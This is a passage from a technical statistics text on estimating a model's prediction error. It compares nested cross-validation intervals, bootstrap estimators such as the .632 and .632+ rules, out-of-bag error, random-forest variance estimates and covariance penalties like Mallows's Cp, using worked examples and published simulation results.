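| Corn or oats, from radar data | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Corn or oats, from radar data | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 1.10 or 1.52 |

Bates and colleagues give two different widths for the last row. The NCV interval's miss rate was closer to the intended 10% than the naive interval's in nearly every row, and it never exceeded 14%. For least squares with 20 features, they report that NCV had good coverage at every sample size, with intervals somewhat too wide in very small samples, while the naive interval had poor coverage until n reached 400.

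The intervals were sometimes much wider than necessary. In the second row, the naive interval missed 14% of the time, and widening it by about 10% should have been enough if the score were centred and normally distributed. The NCV interval was 47% wider than the naive one.

With 50 communities, the interval was on average 2.82 times as wide as the naive one. This is close to the upper limit of √10 ≈ 3.16, which suggests that the limit often applied. The interval still missed the true error 14% of the time. The true error was above the interval 13% of the time, meaning that the model was worse than the interval indicated. The misses are probably one-sided because squared errors have a long right tail. A sample of 50 often contains none of the communities with very large errors, and then both the score and its estimated uncertainty are too low.

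Although the NCV interval is designed to cover Err_XY, it covered Err about as well. Its miscoverage rates for the two never differed by more than six percentage points in these experiments. Bates and colleagues chose Err_XY because the identity holds for it, and they didn't know how to estimate the squared miss for Err in the same way.

*Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation* (Sun and Tibshirani, 2022) extends the method to survival analysis, where researchers predict the time until an event such as death and often lose track of patients before it happens. Sun and Tibshirani measured performance by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. This index has no separate loss for each patient, so they estimated the noise of the outer fold with a jackknife formula,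 which measures how much the index depends on each observation.

In a trial of chemotherapy for colon cancer with 929 patients and 11 features, the naive 90% interval missed 17% of the time, while interval NCV missed 10%. In a dataset of 150 cancer patients and the activity of 180 genes, the rates were 21% and 11%. The largest gap came from a simulation with 100 patients and 150 features, where the naive interval missed 36% of the time and interval NCV missed 13%. These rates are rough because some come from only 100 to 200 repetitions, and the evidence is not fully independent because Tibshirani is an author of both papers. Still, the results are useful evidence that interval NCV works for a measure quite unlike squared error.

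### What it costs

Each repetition of interval NCV sets aside each of the K folds in turn and fits K models for it, K − 1 in the inner cross-validation and one for the outer test. That makes K² fits per repetition, or 20,000 in total for ten folds and 200 repetitions. Half of the inner fits are duplicates, because setting aside fold 3 and then leaving out fold 7 gives the same training set as the reverse order. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count K(K + 1)/2 different fits per repetition, so fitting each one only once reduces the total to 11,000.

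The extra computing time hardly matters for small regressions. Bates and colleagues' experiments took between 6 and 46 seconds per dataset on a personal computer, compared with at most 0.2 seconds for ordinary cross-validation. Analysts can also run the repetitions in parallel. But if one fit takes an hour, 11,000 fits take more than a year of computing time.

Cao and Stringer remove the refitting for some penalised regressions, including ridge regression and smoothing splines, which fit flexible smooth curves. In these models the fitted values are a fixed matrix times the responses, $\hat y=Hy$. Leaving out a set of observations I then changes the errors on them in a predictable way:

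$$y_I-\hat y_I^{(-I)}=(\mathrm{I}-H_{II})^{-1}(y_I-\hat y_I),$$

where $\hat y_I^{(-I)}$ are the predictions of a model fitted without I, $H_{II}$ is the part of H that belongs to those observations, and the upright I is the identity matrix. For one observation, this is the familiar rule that divides the residual by 1 − h. Taking I to be a single fold gives the outer errors, and taking it to be a pair of folds gives the inner ones. One fit to the full data therefore supplies everything that interval NCV needs.

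The shortcut replaces model fits with matrix inversions, so it isn't always faster. It reduces the work by a factor of order n if K grows in proportion to n, but if K stays fixed, the work is of the same order as refitting. For 100 observations and 20 features, Cao and Stringer calculate that the shortcut takes fewer arithmetic operations than refitting with ten folds, but not with five. It also requires squared error and a penalty fixed in advance. If the analyst chooses the penalty from the same responses, H depends on y and the formula no longer describes the whole procedure.

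Cao and Stringer used it to draw intervals around the estimated error of a regression at many penalty strengths. The estimated error changed little over a wide range of penalties and the intervals were wide, so there was little evidence that the penalty with the lowest score was the best. They report that the intervals broadly contained the true errors but don't give miscoverage rates.

### Two central limit theorems

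For large samples, an analyst can also get an interval from a central limit theorem for cross-validation, which shows that the difference between the score and a target approaches a normal distribution as n grows. If the analyst can estimate the standard deviation of that difference, 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the score give a 90% interval. Two such theorems from 2020 use different targets.

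Austern and Zhou, in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (2020), take the average error as the target. The variance in their theorem includes the variation between fitted models, which the naive standard error misses. They estimate this variance by repeatedly running leave-one-out cross-validation on datasets half the size of the original to measure how strongly single observations affect the result. Bates and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible for most algorithms.

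In a least-squares test with 200 observations and 20 features, the estimate gave intervals about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation (NCV), which already had the right coverage. The intervals were no longer too wide with 800 observations, or with 200 observations and five features. So, at least for least squares, the estimate becomes accurate in roughly the same settings as the naive estimate.

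*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) gives intervals for a different target, the average error of the K models fitted in a particular cross-validation run. Its theorem requires only weak stability and also applies to leave-one-out. One of its variance estimates equals the squared naive standard error times (n − 1)/n, so with 100 observations the interval is 0.5% narrower than the naive one. In effect, the paper proves that the naive interval is valid for this target in large samples.

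Each observation's two roles, in validation and in training, explain why. At first order, the score differs from the average error by the sum of the average validation influence and the average training influence. The average error of the fold models differs from the average error by the average training influence alone. The score therefore differs from the fold models' average error only by the average validation influence, which has variance σ_V²/n, the variance that the naive standard error estimates.

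In large samples, a naive 90% interval for the kernel smoother's Brier score would thus miss the fold models' average error 10% of the time, but the algorithm's average error 22% of the time. Covering the fold models' error is of little use to a hospital, which discards those models after computing the score.

Lei simplifies the proofs of both theorems and weakens some of their conditions. Under Lei's stability condition, the two targets coincide in large samples. They differ at first order by the average training influence, so σ_T² must go to zero, as it does when the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports. The naive interval then covers both targets correctly.

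In small samples, the interval can fail even for the fold models' average error. Bates and colleagues ran a least-squares simulation with 100 observations and 20 features, and found that the score estimated this error less precisely than it estimated Err or Err_XY. In theory, this error should have been the easiest of the three to estimate. Both theorems rely on stability, which may not hold when there are few observations or many features.

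Bayle and colleagues report that their intervals and tests outperformed the most popular alternatives on real data with a range of algorithms. This is consistent with the naive interval's poor results elsewhere, because Bayle and colleagues judged the intervals against a different target. Published miscoverage rates are comparable only if the researchers treated the same error as the truth.

O'Connell and Speiser prove another theorem in which the variance includes the joint effects of several observations. It shows that any consistent estimate of this full variance gives a valid interval for the average error at the training size used, provided the variance doesn't vanish in the limit. Estimating the training terms without thousands of fits remains difficult.

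### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

The bootstrap estimates the training terms by simulating new samples. It repeatedly draws n observations with replacement from the data and recomputes the score on each resulting dataset. Because both the training and the test observations change each time, the spread of the scores reflects variation from both.

Applied naively, this would break cross-validation. A bootstrap dataset contains many observations more than once, and a random split would often put copies of the same patient into both the training and the test set. The model would then have seen some of the test cases. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* avoids this by splitting the original patients first:

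1. Draw a bootstrap dataset and record how many times it contains each patient.
2. Adjust the training size. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the patients, so a training set drawn from it has fewer distinct patients than its nominal size.
3. Split the original patients into a training and a test set, and weight each patient by the recorded count. All copies of a patient end up on the same side.
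4. Fit the model, compute the test error, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for several random splits.
5. Start again with a new bootstrap dataset.

The scores now vary with both the bootstrap dataset and the split. A random-effects model estimates one variance for differences between bootstrap datasets and another for differences between splits of the same dataset. The estimated standard deviation between bootstrap datasets is the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the ordinary Monte Carlo cross-validation score and covers the average error at the chosen training size.

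Separating the variation between bootstrap datasets from the variation between splits greatly reduces the number of fits needed. Suppose the true standard error is 0.056 and the score of a single split varies by 0.12 around the average for its bootstrap dataset. Averaging over 20 splits reduces the split noise to 0.027, so the averages for different bootstrap datasets have a standard deviation of 0.062, about 11% too large. The random-effects model subtracts this excess, so the analyst doesn't need hundreds of splits per dataset to make it negligible. According to the paper, the best number of splits per bootstrap dataset depends on the problem but hardly on the total computing budget, so a larger budget should go into more bootstrap datasets.

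With 400 bootstrap datasets and 20 splits each, the method takes 8,000 fits, about as many as interval NCV without duplicates, so the choice between them depends mainly on the target. Like any bootstrap, it also assumes that the algorithm treats a patient with weight 2 much like two similar patients. That is doubtful for unstable algorithms such as one-nearest-neighbour regression, where a second copy of a training point changes nothing.

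### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who propose an interval usually test it on a few tasks they chose, but a method that works for least squares and squared error may fail for a different loss on the same data. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison. It evaluates 13 methods on 19 tabular regression and classification problems, using seven learning algorithms and eight loss functions.

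*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) tests two variance estimates, "Nested-CV" and "CLT", that could be mistaken for those of interval NCV and of Bayle and colleagues. In simulated least-squares regressions, both were unstable, sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. The "Nested-CV" estimate is the variance of the score across repeated divisions of one dataset into folds. This is split noise, which is almost no guide to sampling variance, and it has no connection to the hold-out identity behind interval NCV. The "CLT" estimate is the variance between the K fold scores, divided by K. It resembles the naive formula, but with five folds it uses only five numbers, while the estimate of Bayle and colleagues uses all n losses.

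McAlinn and Takanashi also measure a different variance. They subtract the noise in the test responses from the loss because they want to know how close the fitted model is to the true regression function. In their setting, with 1,000 observations, ten features and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives a variance of about 0.00004 for ten folds. An ordinary cross-validation score would have a variance of about 0.002, some 45 times as large, because it includes that noise. Their results are therefore not evidence against interval NCV or the theorem of Bayle and colleagues, and the variance from their formula is far too small to use for an error bar on an ordinary cross-validation score.

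## Does the bootstrap give a steadier estimate?

In small samples, a cross-validation score is usually inaccurate because of its variance, not its bias. Efron made this point in 1983, writing that leave-one-out is nearly unbiased but often has "unacceptably high variability". He proposed using the bootstrap, which accepts a little bias in exchange for much less variance. Here the bootstrap replaces the cross-validation score, whereas the previous section used it to put an error bar around that score.

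A bootstrap sample is n draws with replacement from the n observations. Each draw misses a given observation with probability 1 − 1/n, so the whole sample misses it with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\approx e^{-1}=0.368 .$$

On average, a bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct observations.

Efron's ordinary bootstrap uses these samples to estimate the optimism. It fits a model to each one and subtracts the model's error on the bootstrap sample from its error on the original data. It then adds the average difference to the apparent error. This correction varies little but tends to be too small, because most of the original observations were also used to fit the model. With 14 cases and five features, the optimism averaged 18.4 percentage points, but the ordinary bootstrap added only 10.3.

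Efron tried several ways to improve the bootstrap estimate. A "double bootstrap", which bootstraps the estimate a second time, removed its bias but left its overall error about the same. A "randomized bootstrap", which gives each case a small chance of being drawn with the opposite label, did better. The best results came from testing only on the observations that a bootstrap sample leaves out.

### The .632 rule

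Let $C_i$ be the set of bootstrap samples that don't contain observation i, and let $\hat f^{*b}$ be the model fitted to bootstrap sample b. The leave-one-out bootstrap error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{b\in C_i}\ell\big(\hat f^{*b}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The bootstrap estimate is a smoothed version of leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each patient as right or wrong under a single model. With 200 bootstrap samples, about 74 of the models are trained without a given patient. If 30 of those misclassify the patient, the patient's loss is 0.41. A small change in the data can change a borderline patient's loss from 0 to 1 in cross-validation, but it shifts the bootstrap average only slightly.

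The smoothing makes the estimate too high because each model is fitted to fewer distinct observations. Efron showed that the estimate's expected value is close to the average error of a model fitted to n/2 observations. This is fewer than the roughly 0.632n distinct observations in a bootstrap sample, because resampling also gives those observations unequal weights. Suppose the model predicts new measurements by the average of n old ones, each with variance σ². That average has variance σ²/n. Resampling adds about σ²/n, and the total, 2σ²/n, is the variance of an average of n/2 measurements.

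The .632 rule offsets this upward bias with the downward bias of the apparent error, written $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(.632)}=0.368\,\overline{\mathrm{err}}+0.632\,\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)} .$$

Efron justified the weights by the distance between test cases and training data:

1. Measure distance so that a new case lies on average 1/n from the nearest training observation. With only 0.632n distinct observations, the average distance is 1/(0.632n).
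2. Suppose that the expected error rises linearly with distance, from ν at distance zero with slope β. The apparent error tests at distance zero, so it estimates ν.
3. The average error is then ν + β/n, and the leave-one-out bootstrap estimates ν + β/(0.632n).
4. Weighting these by 0.368 and 0.632 gives 0.368ν + 0.632ν + β/n = ν + β/n, which is the average error.

Efron called this motivation weak and left open the possibility that the rule's success was a fluke, but the rule does pass a simple check. When the prediction is the average of n measurements, the expected value of the apparent error is σ²(1 − 1/n), and that of the leave-one-out bootstrap is about σ²(1 + 2/n). The rule combines them into σ²(1 + 0.90/n), very close to the true prediction error of σ²(1 + 1/n).

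Efron compared the estimators in five small simulations. Four used a linear classification rule, and the fifth used logistic regression with stepwise feature selection. The table gives each estimator's root mean squared error in estimating the fitted model's true error, in percentage points. The last column adds the true average optimism to the apparent error, as a benchmark that an analyst could not compute in practice.

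| Cases, features | Apparent error | Leave-one-out | Ordinary bootstrap | .632 rule | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 2 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 20, 2 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 14, 5 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| 20, 5 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| 20, 4 (stepwise logistic) | 13.6 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In two of the five experiments, leave-one-out was further from the true error than the apparent error it is supposed to correct. Its correction had a standard deviation of 7 to 12 points between datasets, compared with 3 to 4 for the .632 rule. The .632 rule's correction averaged between 79% and 100% of the true optimism, so it had some downward bias, but this had little effect on its accuracy.

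Even the .632 rule was typically off by about 10 points. The benchmark was off by nearly as much, so most of the .632 rule's remaining inaccuracy came from variation in the true error that none of these methods could track. With 100 cases, all the estimators were much more accurate, though leave-one-out and the ordinary bootstrap were still noticeably the worst.

### Random labels and the .632+ correction

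The .632 rule fails badly for algorithms that fit their training data perfectly. Efron and Tibshirani credit the following example to Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. Suppose that the labels are coin flips unrelated to the features, and the analyst uses a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Its true error is 0.5. Its apparent error is 0, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour. The leave-one-out bootstrap correctly gives 0.5 on average, but the rule returns

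$$0.368\times 0+0.632\times 0.5=0.316 .$$

The argument about distance fails here because the error jumps from 0 at the training points to 0.5 everywhere else, rather than rising linearly.

Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ rule replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off at the no-information error rate γ, the error the model would have if features and responses were unrelated. The analyst estimates γ by comparing every response with every prediction, including predictions for other observations. If 60% of the responses belong to one of two classes and the model predicts that class 70% of the time, then γ = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

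The relative overfitting rate measures how far the leave-one-out bootstrap has climbed from the apparent error towards this ceiling:

$$R=\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}-\overline{\mathrm{err}}}{\gamma-\overline{\mathrm{err}}} .$$

Suppose that the gap between the ceiling and the expected error shrinks exponentially with distance, from γ − ν at distance zero to $(\gamma-\nu)e^{-\beta\Delta}$ at distance Δ. Distances to the nearest training point follow roughly an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, or 1/(0.632n) for bootstrap samples. Averaging over them gives

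$$\mathrm{Err}-\nu=(\gamma-\nu)\frac{\beta}{n+\beta},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}\big]-\nu=(\gamma-\nu)\frac{\beta}{0.632n+\beta} .$$

The last fraction is R. Solving it for β and substituting the result into the first equation gives the new weight on the leave-one-out bootstrap:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(.632+)}=(1-w)\,\overline{\mathrm{err}}+w\,\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)},\qquad w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R} .$$

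Without overfitting, R = 0 and w = 0.632, as in the original rule. In the coin-flip example, R = (0.5 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 1, so w = 1 and the estimate is 0.5.

In real samples the correction is somewhat too small, because the rule also caps the leave-one-out bootstrap at the estimated γ, which removes overestimates but not underestimates. In two simulations with random labels and one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, the .632+ estimate averaged 0.41 with 14 cases and 0.44 with 20, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for the .632 rule.

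### Twenty-four experiments

Efron and Tibshirani tested the .632+ rule in 24 experiments with training sets of 14 to 100 cases. The algorithms were linear and quadratic discriminants, nearest-neighbour classifiers and classification trees. Seven experiments had features that carried no information. Five drew small training sets from real data on vehicles, breast cancer and soybeans. Each experiment used 50 or 200 training sets, with 50 bootstrap samples from each.

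The leave-one-out bootstrap always had a smaller standard deviation than leave-one-out cross-validation. The median ratio was 0.79, a reduction equivalent to having about 60% more training data, but the bootstrap's estimates were typically 7% higher. The median ratio of the .632+ rule's root mean squared error to that of cross-validation was 0.78 when the target was the fitted model's error and 0.72 when it was the average error.

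Part of the gain comes from capping the estimate at γ, especially in the seven experiments without information. Cross-validation would benefit from the same cap but would no longer be nearly unbiased.

Part of the bootstrap's advantage also comes from extra computation. Kim (2009) argues in *Estimating classification error rate* that comparing the bootstrap with ordinary cross-validation is unfair because the bootstrap fits many more models. With 14 cases, leave-one-out fits 14 models and the bootstrap fits 50. Efron and Tibshirani also ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, which takes 50 fits too. The table shows the root mean squared error of each method's estimates, in percentage points, for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers.

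| Cases, features | True error | Leave-one-out | Five-fold, repeated 10 times | .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 5 | 29% | 15.1 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| 14, 5, random labels | 50% | 16.8 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 12.8 |
| 20, 2 | 42% | 12.3 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| 20, 2, random labels | 50% | 13.6 | 11.7 | 19.0 | 9.2 |

The .632+ rule reduces the estimate's error by 20% to 32% compared with leave-one-out, and by 7% to 21% compared with repeated five-fold cross-validation. Repetition alone therefore provides a good part of the improvement for this unstable algorithm. With more than 50 observations, the 50 bootstrap fits are fewer than leave-one-out needs. Random resamples test observations unevenly, but with 50 of them the resulting noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, compared with a total standard deviation of about 0.10.

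The same bootstrap samples also provide a standard error for the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate. Efron and Tibshirani calculate how much the estimate would change if observation $i$ got slightly more weight. This influence, $D_i$, has two parts: one depends on the observation's own average held-out loss, and the other is the covariance, across bootstrap samples, between the number of times the observation appears and the model's errors on the observations left out. The standard error is $\sqrt{\sum_i D_i^2}$.

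The second part accounts for the observation's role in training, which the naive standard error ignores, so the new standard error is usually larger. In one dataset of 20 cases, 1,000 bootstrap samples gave a standard error of 0.100, while the true standard deviation across datasets was 0.110. With 100 bootstrap samples, the standard error estimates averaged 0.121 because resampling noise inflates them. One dataset is weak evidence for the method. The method also doesn't apply directly to the .632+ rule, whose apparent error can jump when the data change slightly. For that rule, Efron and Tibshirani suggest scaling the standard error by the ratio of the two estimates.

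### Smooth losses and the remaining noise

Bootstrap smoothing helps most when a small change in the data can flip a prediction from right to wrong. The majority-class algorithm is an extreme example. With 50 labels of each class, leave-one-out cross-validation estimates its error as 100%. For each label, the leave-one-out bootstrap draws 100 labels from the other 99. If coin flips break ties, the algorithm still predicts the removed label's class about 46% of the time, so the estimated error is about 54%. Over repeated datasets of 100 coin-flip labels, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.04 with the bootstrap, compared with 0.15 with leave-one-out cross-validation.

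With squared error and a smooth algorithm, the bootstrap may be no steadier than cross-validation. If the model predicts new measurements by the average of old ones, the apparent error, the leave-one-out score, the leave-one-out bootstrap and the .632 estimate are all fixed multiples of the sample variance, so they differ in bias but are equally noisy relative to their size. Efron and Tibshirani expected little difference between cross-validation and the leave-one-out bootstrap in smooth problems. The bootstrap can still have some advantage, however. In the transplant simulation in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, which scored a logistic regression with a smooth loss, the .632 rule's typical estimation error was 17% smaller than cross-validation's.

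The bootstrap also doesn't provide more information about the particular model that was fitted, since the proof by Bates and colleagues for linear models covers the .632 rule and the leave-one-out bootstrap too. In that setting, both methods estimate the average error, so a steadier estimate is a better estimate of that average.

### Many genes and few patients

The bias of the .632+ rule becomes serious when an algorithm selects a few useful features from a very large number. Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005), in *Prediction error estimation*, compared resampling methods on simulated, gene-expression and protein data. Leave-one-out, five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation and the .632+ rule had the lowest mean squared errors, but the .632+ rule was "quite biased" in small samples with a strong signal. The differences between methods shrank as the number of specimens grew.

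Jiang and Simon examined this bias more closely in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*. They simulated datasets of 20 patients with 800 genes each, selected the ten most promising genes afresh in every resample, and fitted a simple linear classifier. They tested two cases, one where no genes differed between the classes and one where 2% did. The table gives the average estimates and their root mean squared errors over 1,000 datasets.

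| Method | No signal: average | Miss | Signal: average | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 50.0% | – | 18.4% | – |
| Leave-one-out | 52.7% | 20.7 | 20.6% | 13.8 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 53.8% | 7.1 | 35.9% | 19.5 |
| .632 | 34.4% | 16.1 | 22.9% | 8.4 |
| .632+ | 51.6% | 5.5 | 31.8% | 16.4 |
| Adjusted bootstrap | 53.4% | 13.4 | 23.7% | 12.6 |

The .632+ rule was the best method when there was no signal, but it did worse than leave-one-out cross-validation when there was one. With a signal, the apparent error averaged 0.6% and the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate averaged 35.9%. If γ is 50%, then R is 0.71 and w is 0.86, so nearly all the weight goes to the leave-one-out bootstrap. But that estimate is too high, because the classifier finds the right genes much less reliably when it is trained on fewer distinct patients. The rule gives the same weight whether the gap between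 the two estimates comes from this or from overfitting to useless features. The plain .632 rule did best with a signal, but it would give an error of about 34% for a classifier that does no better than guessing.

Jiang and Simon's adjusted bootstrap is designed to measure how fast the error falls with more data. It leaves out one patient at a time and draws bootstrap samples from the others, in several sizes from 0.75n to 10n. Larger samples contain more distinct patients. The method fits the curve $am^{-\alpha}+b$ to the estimated error as a function of the number m of distinct patients, and uses the curve's value at m = n as its estimate. In their simulations it was never biased downward, but it lost much of the bootstrap's steadiness. When there was a signal, its estimates typically missed the true error by only slightly less than those of leave-one-out.

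A test on real data gave a similar ranking of the biases. Jiang and Simon repeatedly drew 14 or 20 patients from a lymphoma study of 240 and used the rest to measure the true error. The .632+ rule overestimated that error by 51% with 14 patients and by 33% with 20, while the adjusted bootstrap overestimated it by 20% and 14%. Leave-one-out estimates again varied the most.

*Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I* (Martin and Hirschberg, 1996) favoured cross-validation with ten or more folds, but it predates the .632+ rule. The later results suggest that the choice should depend on the kind of problem. The .632+ rule is attractive for small samples with few features and a misclassification loss. With thousands of candidate features, repeated ten-fold cross-validation has a more predictable bias, because each model trains on 90% of the data.

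### Out-of-bag error

Some algorithms already fit their models to bootstrap samples. Bagging fits one model to each of many bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. A random forest does this with decision trees, and also restricts each split to a random subset of the features. Each observation is left out of the bootstrap samples for about 37% of the trees. The out-of-bag error is the average loss when each observation is predicted by averaging the predictions of only the trees fitted without it, so computing it requires no further fitting.

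The leave-one-out bootstrap uses the same trees as the out-of-bag error, but it averages the trees' losses instead of computing the loss of their average prediction. For squared error, the average loss is larger by the variance of the trees' predictions. The leave-one-out bootstrap therefore estimates the error of a single tree, while the out-of-bag error estimates the error of the forest.

Out-of-bag error also avoids most of the upward bias. Each tree is grown on only about 63% of the distinct observations, but so are the trees in the final forest. The trees that omit observation i form a smaller forest grown on the other n − 1 observations, so the out-of-bag error is close to leave-one-out cross-validation of the forest. If the full forest has 500 trees, the smaller one has about 184, which is usually enough for a stable average.

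This similarity also limits how steady the estimate can be. For classification, Jiang and Simon took a majority vote of the models that omitted each patient, so each patient again counted as either right or wrong. The out-of-bag error was often about as variable as the leave-one-out error. They also report that it was too low for classification trees. With 40 patients and a strong signal, it averaged 12.3%, while the true error of a single tree was 22.1%. But a vote of many trees is usually more accurate than one tree, so much of this gap is probably due to the out-of-bag error measuring the vote rather than a single tree.

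### Error bars for a bagged prediction

Bootstrap samples can also show how much a bagged prediction would change with a new training set. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, estimate this variance with the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how a result responds to a tiny change in the weight of each observation. For a prediction at a point x, the formula is

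$$\hat V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}_*\big(N_i,\,t(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times observation i appears in a bootstrap sample, $t(x)$ is the prediction of the model fitted to that sample, and the covariance is taken across bootstrap samples. An observation matters a lot if the prediction changes noticeably with the number of copies of it.

This differs from prediction error. If each model averages n measurements, the covariance for observation i is $(y_i-\bar y)/n$, and the formula gives the usual estimate of the variance of an average, about σ²/n. With 100 measurements of variance 1, that is 0.01, whereas the expected squared error for a new measurement is 1.01 because it includes that measurement's noise. For other models, prediction error also includes any systematic bias in the predictions.

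The formula needs a correction when the number B of bootstrap samples is limited. Each estimated covariance contains random noise, and squaring it biases the estimate upward. Over n observations, the bias is about n/B times the variance of the individual models' predictions. In the example with 100 measurements, 100 bootstrap samples would double the estimate to 0.02, and 1,000 would raise it by 10%. Wager and colleagues subtract an estimate of this bias. With this correction, the number of bootstrap samples needed grows in proportion to n rather than $n^{1.5}$. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) gives large-sample theory for using the infinitesimal jackknife with a wide class of forests.

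Wager and colleagues trained a random forest on 314 cars to predict fuel consumption. For one car, a cross between a passenger car and a truck, the prediction was almost exactly right, but its standard error was 2 miles per gallon, so a different training set could easily have given a worse prediction. For many other cars, the actual consumption lay outside the error bar, which doesn't include the variation that the features can't explain.

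In a second example, Wager and colleagues trained three forests on 3,065 emails to recognise spam, with 5, 19 or all 57 features available at each split. The forests were 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7% accurate, but the standard errors of their predictions differed greatly. With 57 features, many predictions were unstable, so more data could improve them. With five features, almost all standard errors were below 0.1, yet the forest gave more cautious probabilities than the one with 19. They concluded that this forest was probably limited mainly by bias, which more emails would do little to fix.

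## Can a model of the noise replace held-out data?

Cross-validation and the bootstrap avoid the optimism of the apparent error by testing models on observations they weren't trained on. The covariance penalty method trains the model on every observation and adds the expected optimism to its apparent error. Calculating the expected optimism requires assumptions about the noise in the responses. If those assumptions are right, the resulting error estimate can vary much less than a cross-validation score.

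The basic version treats the features as fixed. Imagine measuring a new response $y_i'$ at each of the n observed feature values, with the same distribution as the old response $y_i$ but independent of it. The fixed-X error is the fitted model's expected loss on these new responses. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for observation i and the loss is squared error, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat y_i)^2\big]=2\big(\mathbb{E}[y_i\hat y_i]-\mathbb{E}[y_i']\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]\big)=2\,\mathrm{cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

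The squared terms cancel because old and new responses have the same distribution, and $y_i'$ is independent of $\hat y_i$. Averaging over the observations gives the estimate

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{cov}(y_i,\hat y_i),$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ is the apparent error. The covariance measures how strongly each response influences its own prediction. It is zero if the algorithm ignores the responses, and the apparent error then needs no correction. One-nearest-neighbour regression is the opposite extreme. At each training point it predicts the response it saw there, so the apparent error is zero and each covariance equals the noise variance σ². The formula gives 2σ², which is correct, because the old and the new response each contribute σ² to their expected squared difference.

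### Mallows's C_p

In least squares, the covariance is σ² times h, the pull of a point on its own prediction. The values of h add up to the number of coefficients p, so the estimate becomes

$$C_p=\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n},$$

which the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1973. For Efron's fourth-degree polynomial, with 20 points, five coefficients and a noise variance of 2, the penalty is 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1.00. The estimate is therefore 1.99 + 1.00 = 2.99. The true error was 2.40 and the leave-one-out estimate 3.59, so the penalty halves the overestimate.

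Both estimates are too high partly because the apparent error was unusually high, at 1.99 instead of about 1.5. C_p adds a constant to this number, while leave-one-out effectively multiplies it. If every point had a pull of 0.25, the leave-one-out score would be 1.99/0.75² = 3.54, close to the actual 3.59. Over repeated samples, C_p would have a standard deviation of 0.55, and this equal-pull version of leave-one-out would have one of 0.97.

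An analyst who didn't know the noise variance σ² could estimate it from the residuals. The estimate here is 2.65, which raises C_p to 3.32, so much of the advantage in this example came from knowing σ².

### Other algorithms and losses

For algorithms other than least squares, the covariances usually have no simple formula. If the noise is normal and the predictions change smoothly enough with the responses, Charles Stein's formula from 1981 helps:

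$$\mathrm{cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}\right].$$

The analyst calculates how much each prediction would change if its own response changed slightly, adds up these sensitivities, and multiplies the sum by 2σ²/n. Adding the result to the apparent error gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For the lasso, the expected sum equals the expected number of nonzero coefficients, according to results summarised in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017). With 100 observations and σ² = 1, a lasso fit that keeps eight of 1,000 features would have 0.16 added to its apparent error.

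Stein's formula doesn't cover algorithms whose predictions jump, such as classification trees. For these, Efron proposed the parametric bootstrap:

1. Estimate the mean of every response and the distribution of the noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the estimated probability provides both.
2. Simulate a new set of responses from these estimates, leaving the features unchanged.
3. Run the whole algorithm on the simulated responses and record its predictions.
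4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and calculate the covariance between each simulated response and its own prediction.
5. Add 2/n times the sum of the covariances to the apparent error.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, applied this to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. A logistic regression predicted success or failure from the distance of the kick and misclassified 31 kicks. The bootstrap estimate of the optimism was small, 1.2 percentage points, because the model had only two coefficients. When Efron fitted the model to a random 20 of the kicks, it misclassified eight, and the estimated optimism rose to 5.9 points. The squared-error formula applies here because the squared difference between a 0-or-1 prediction and a 0-or-1 outcome is the misclassification loss.

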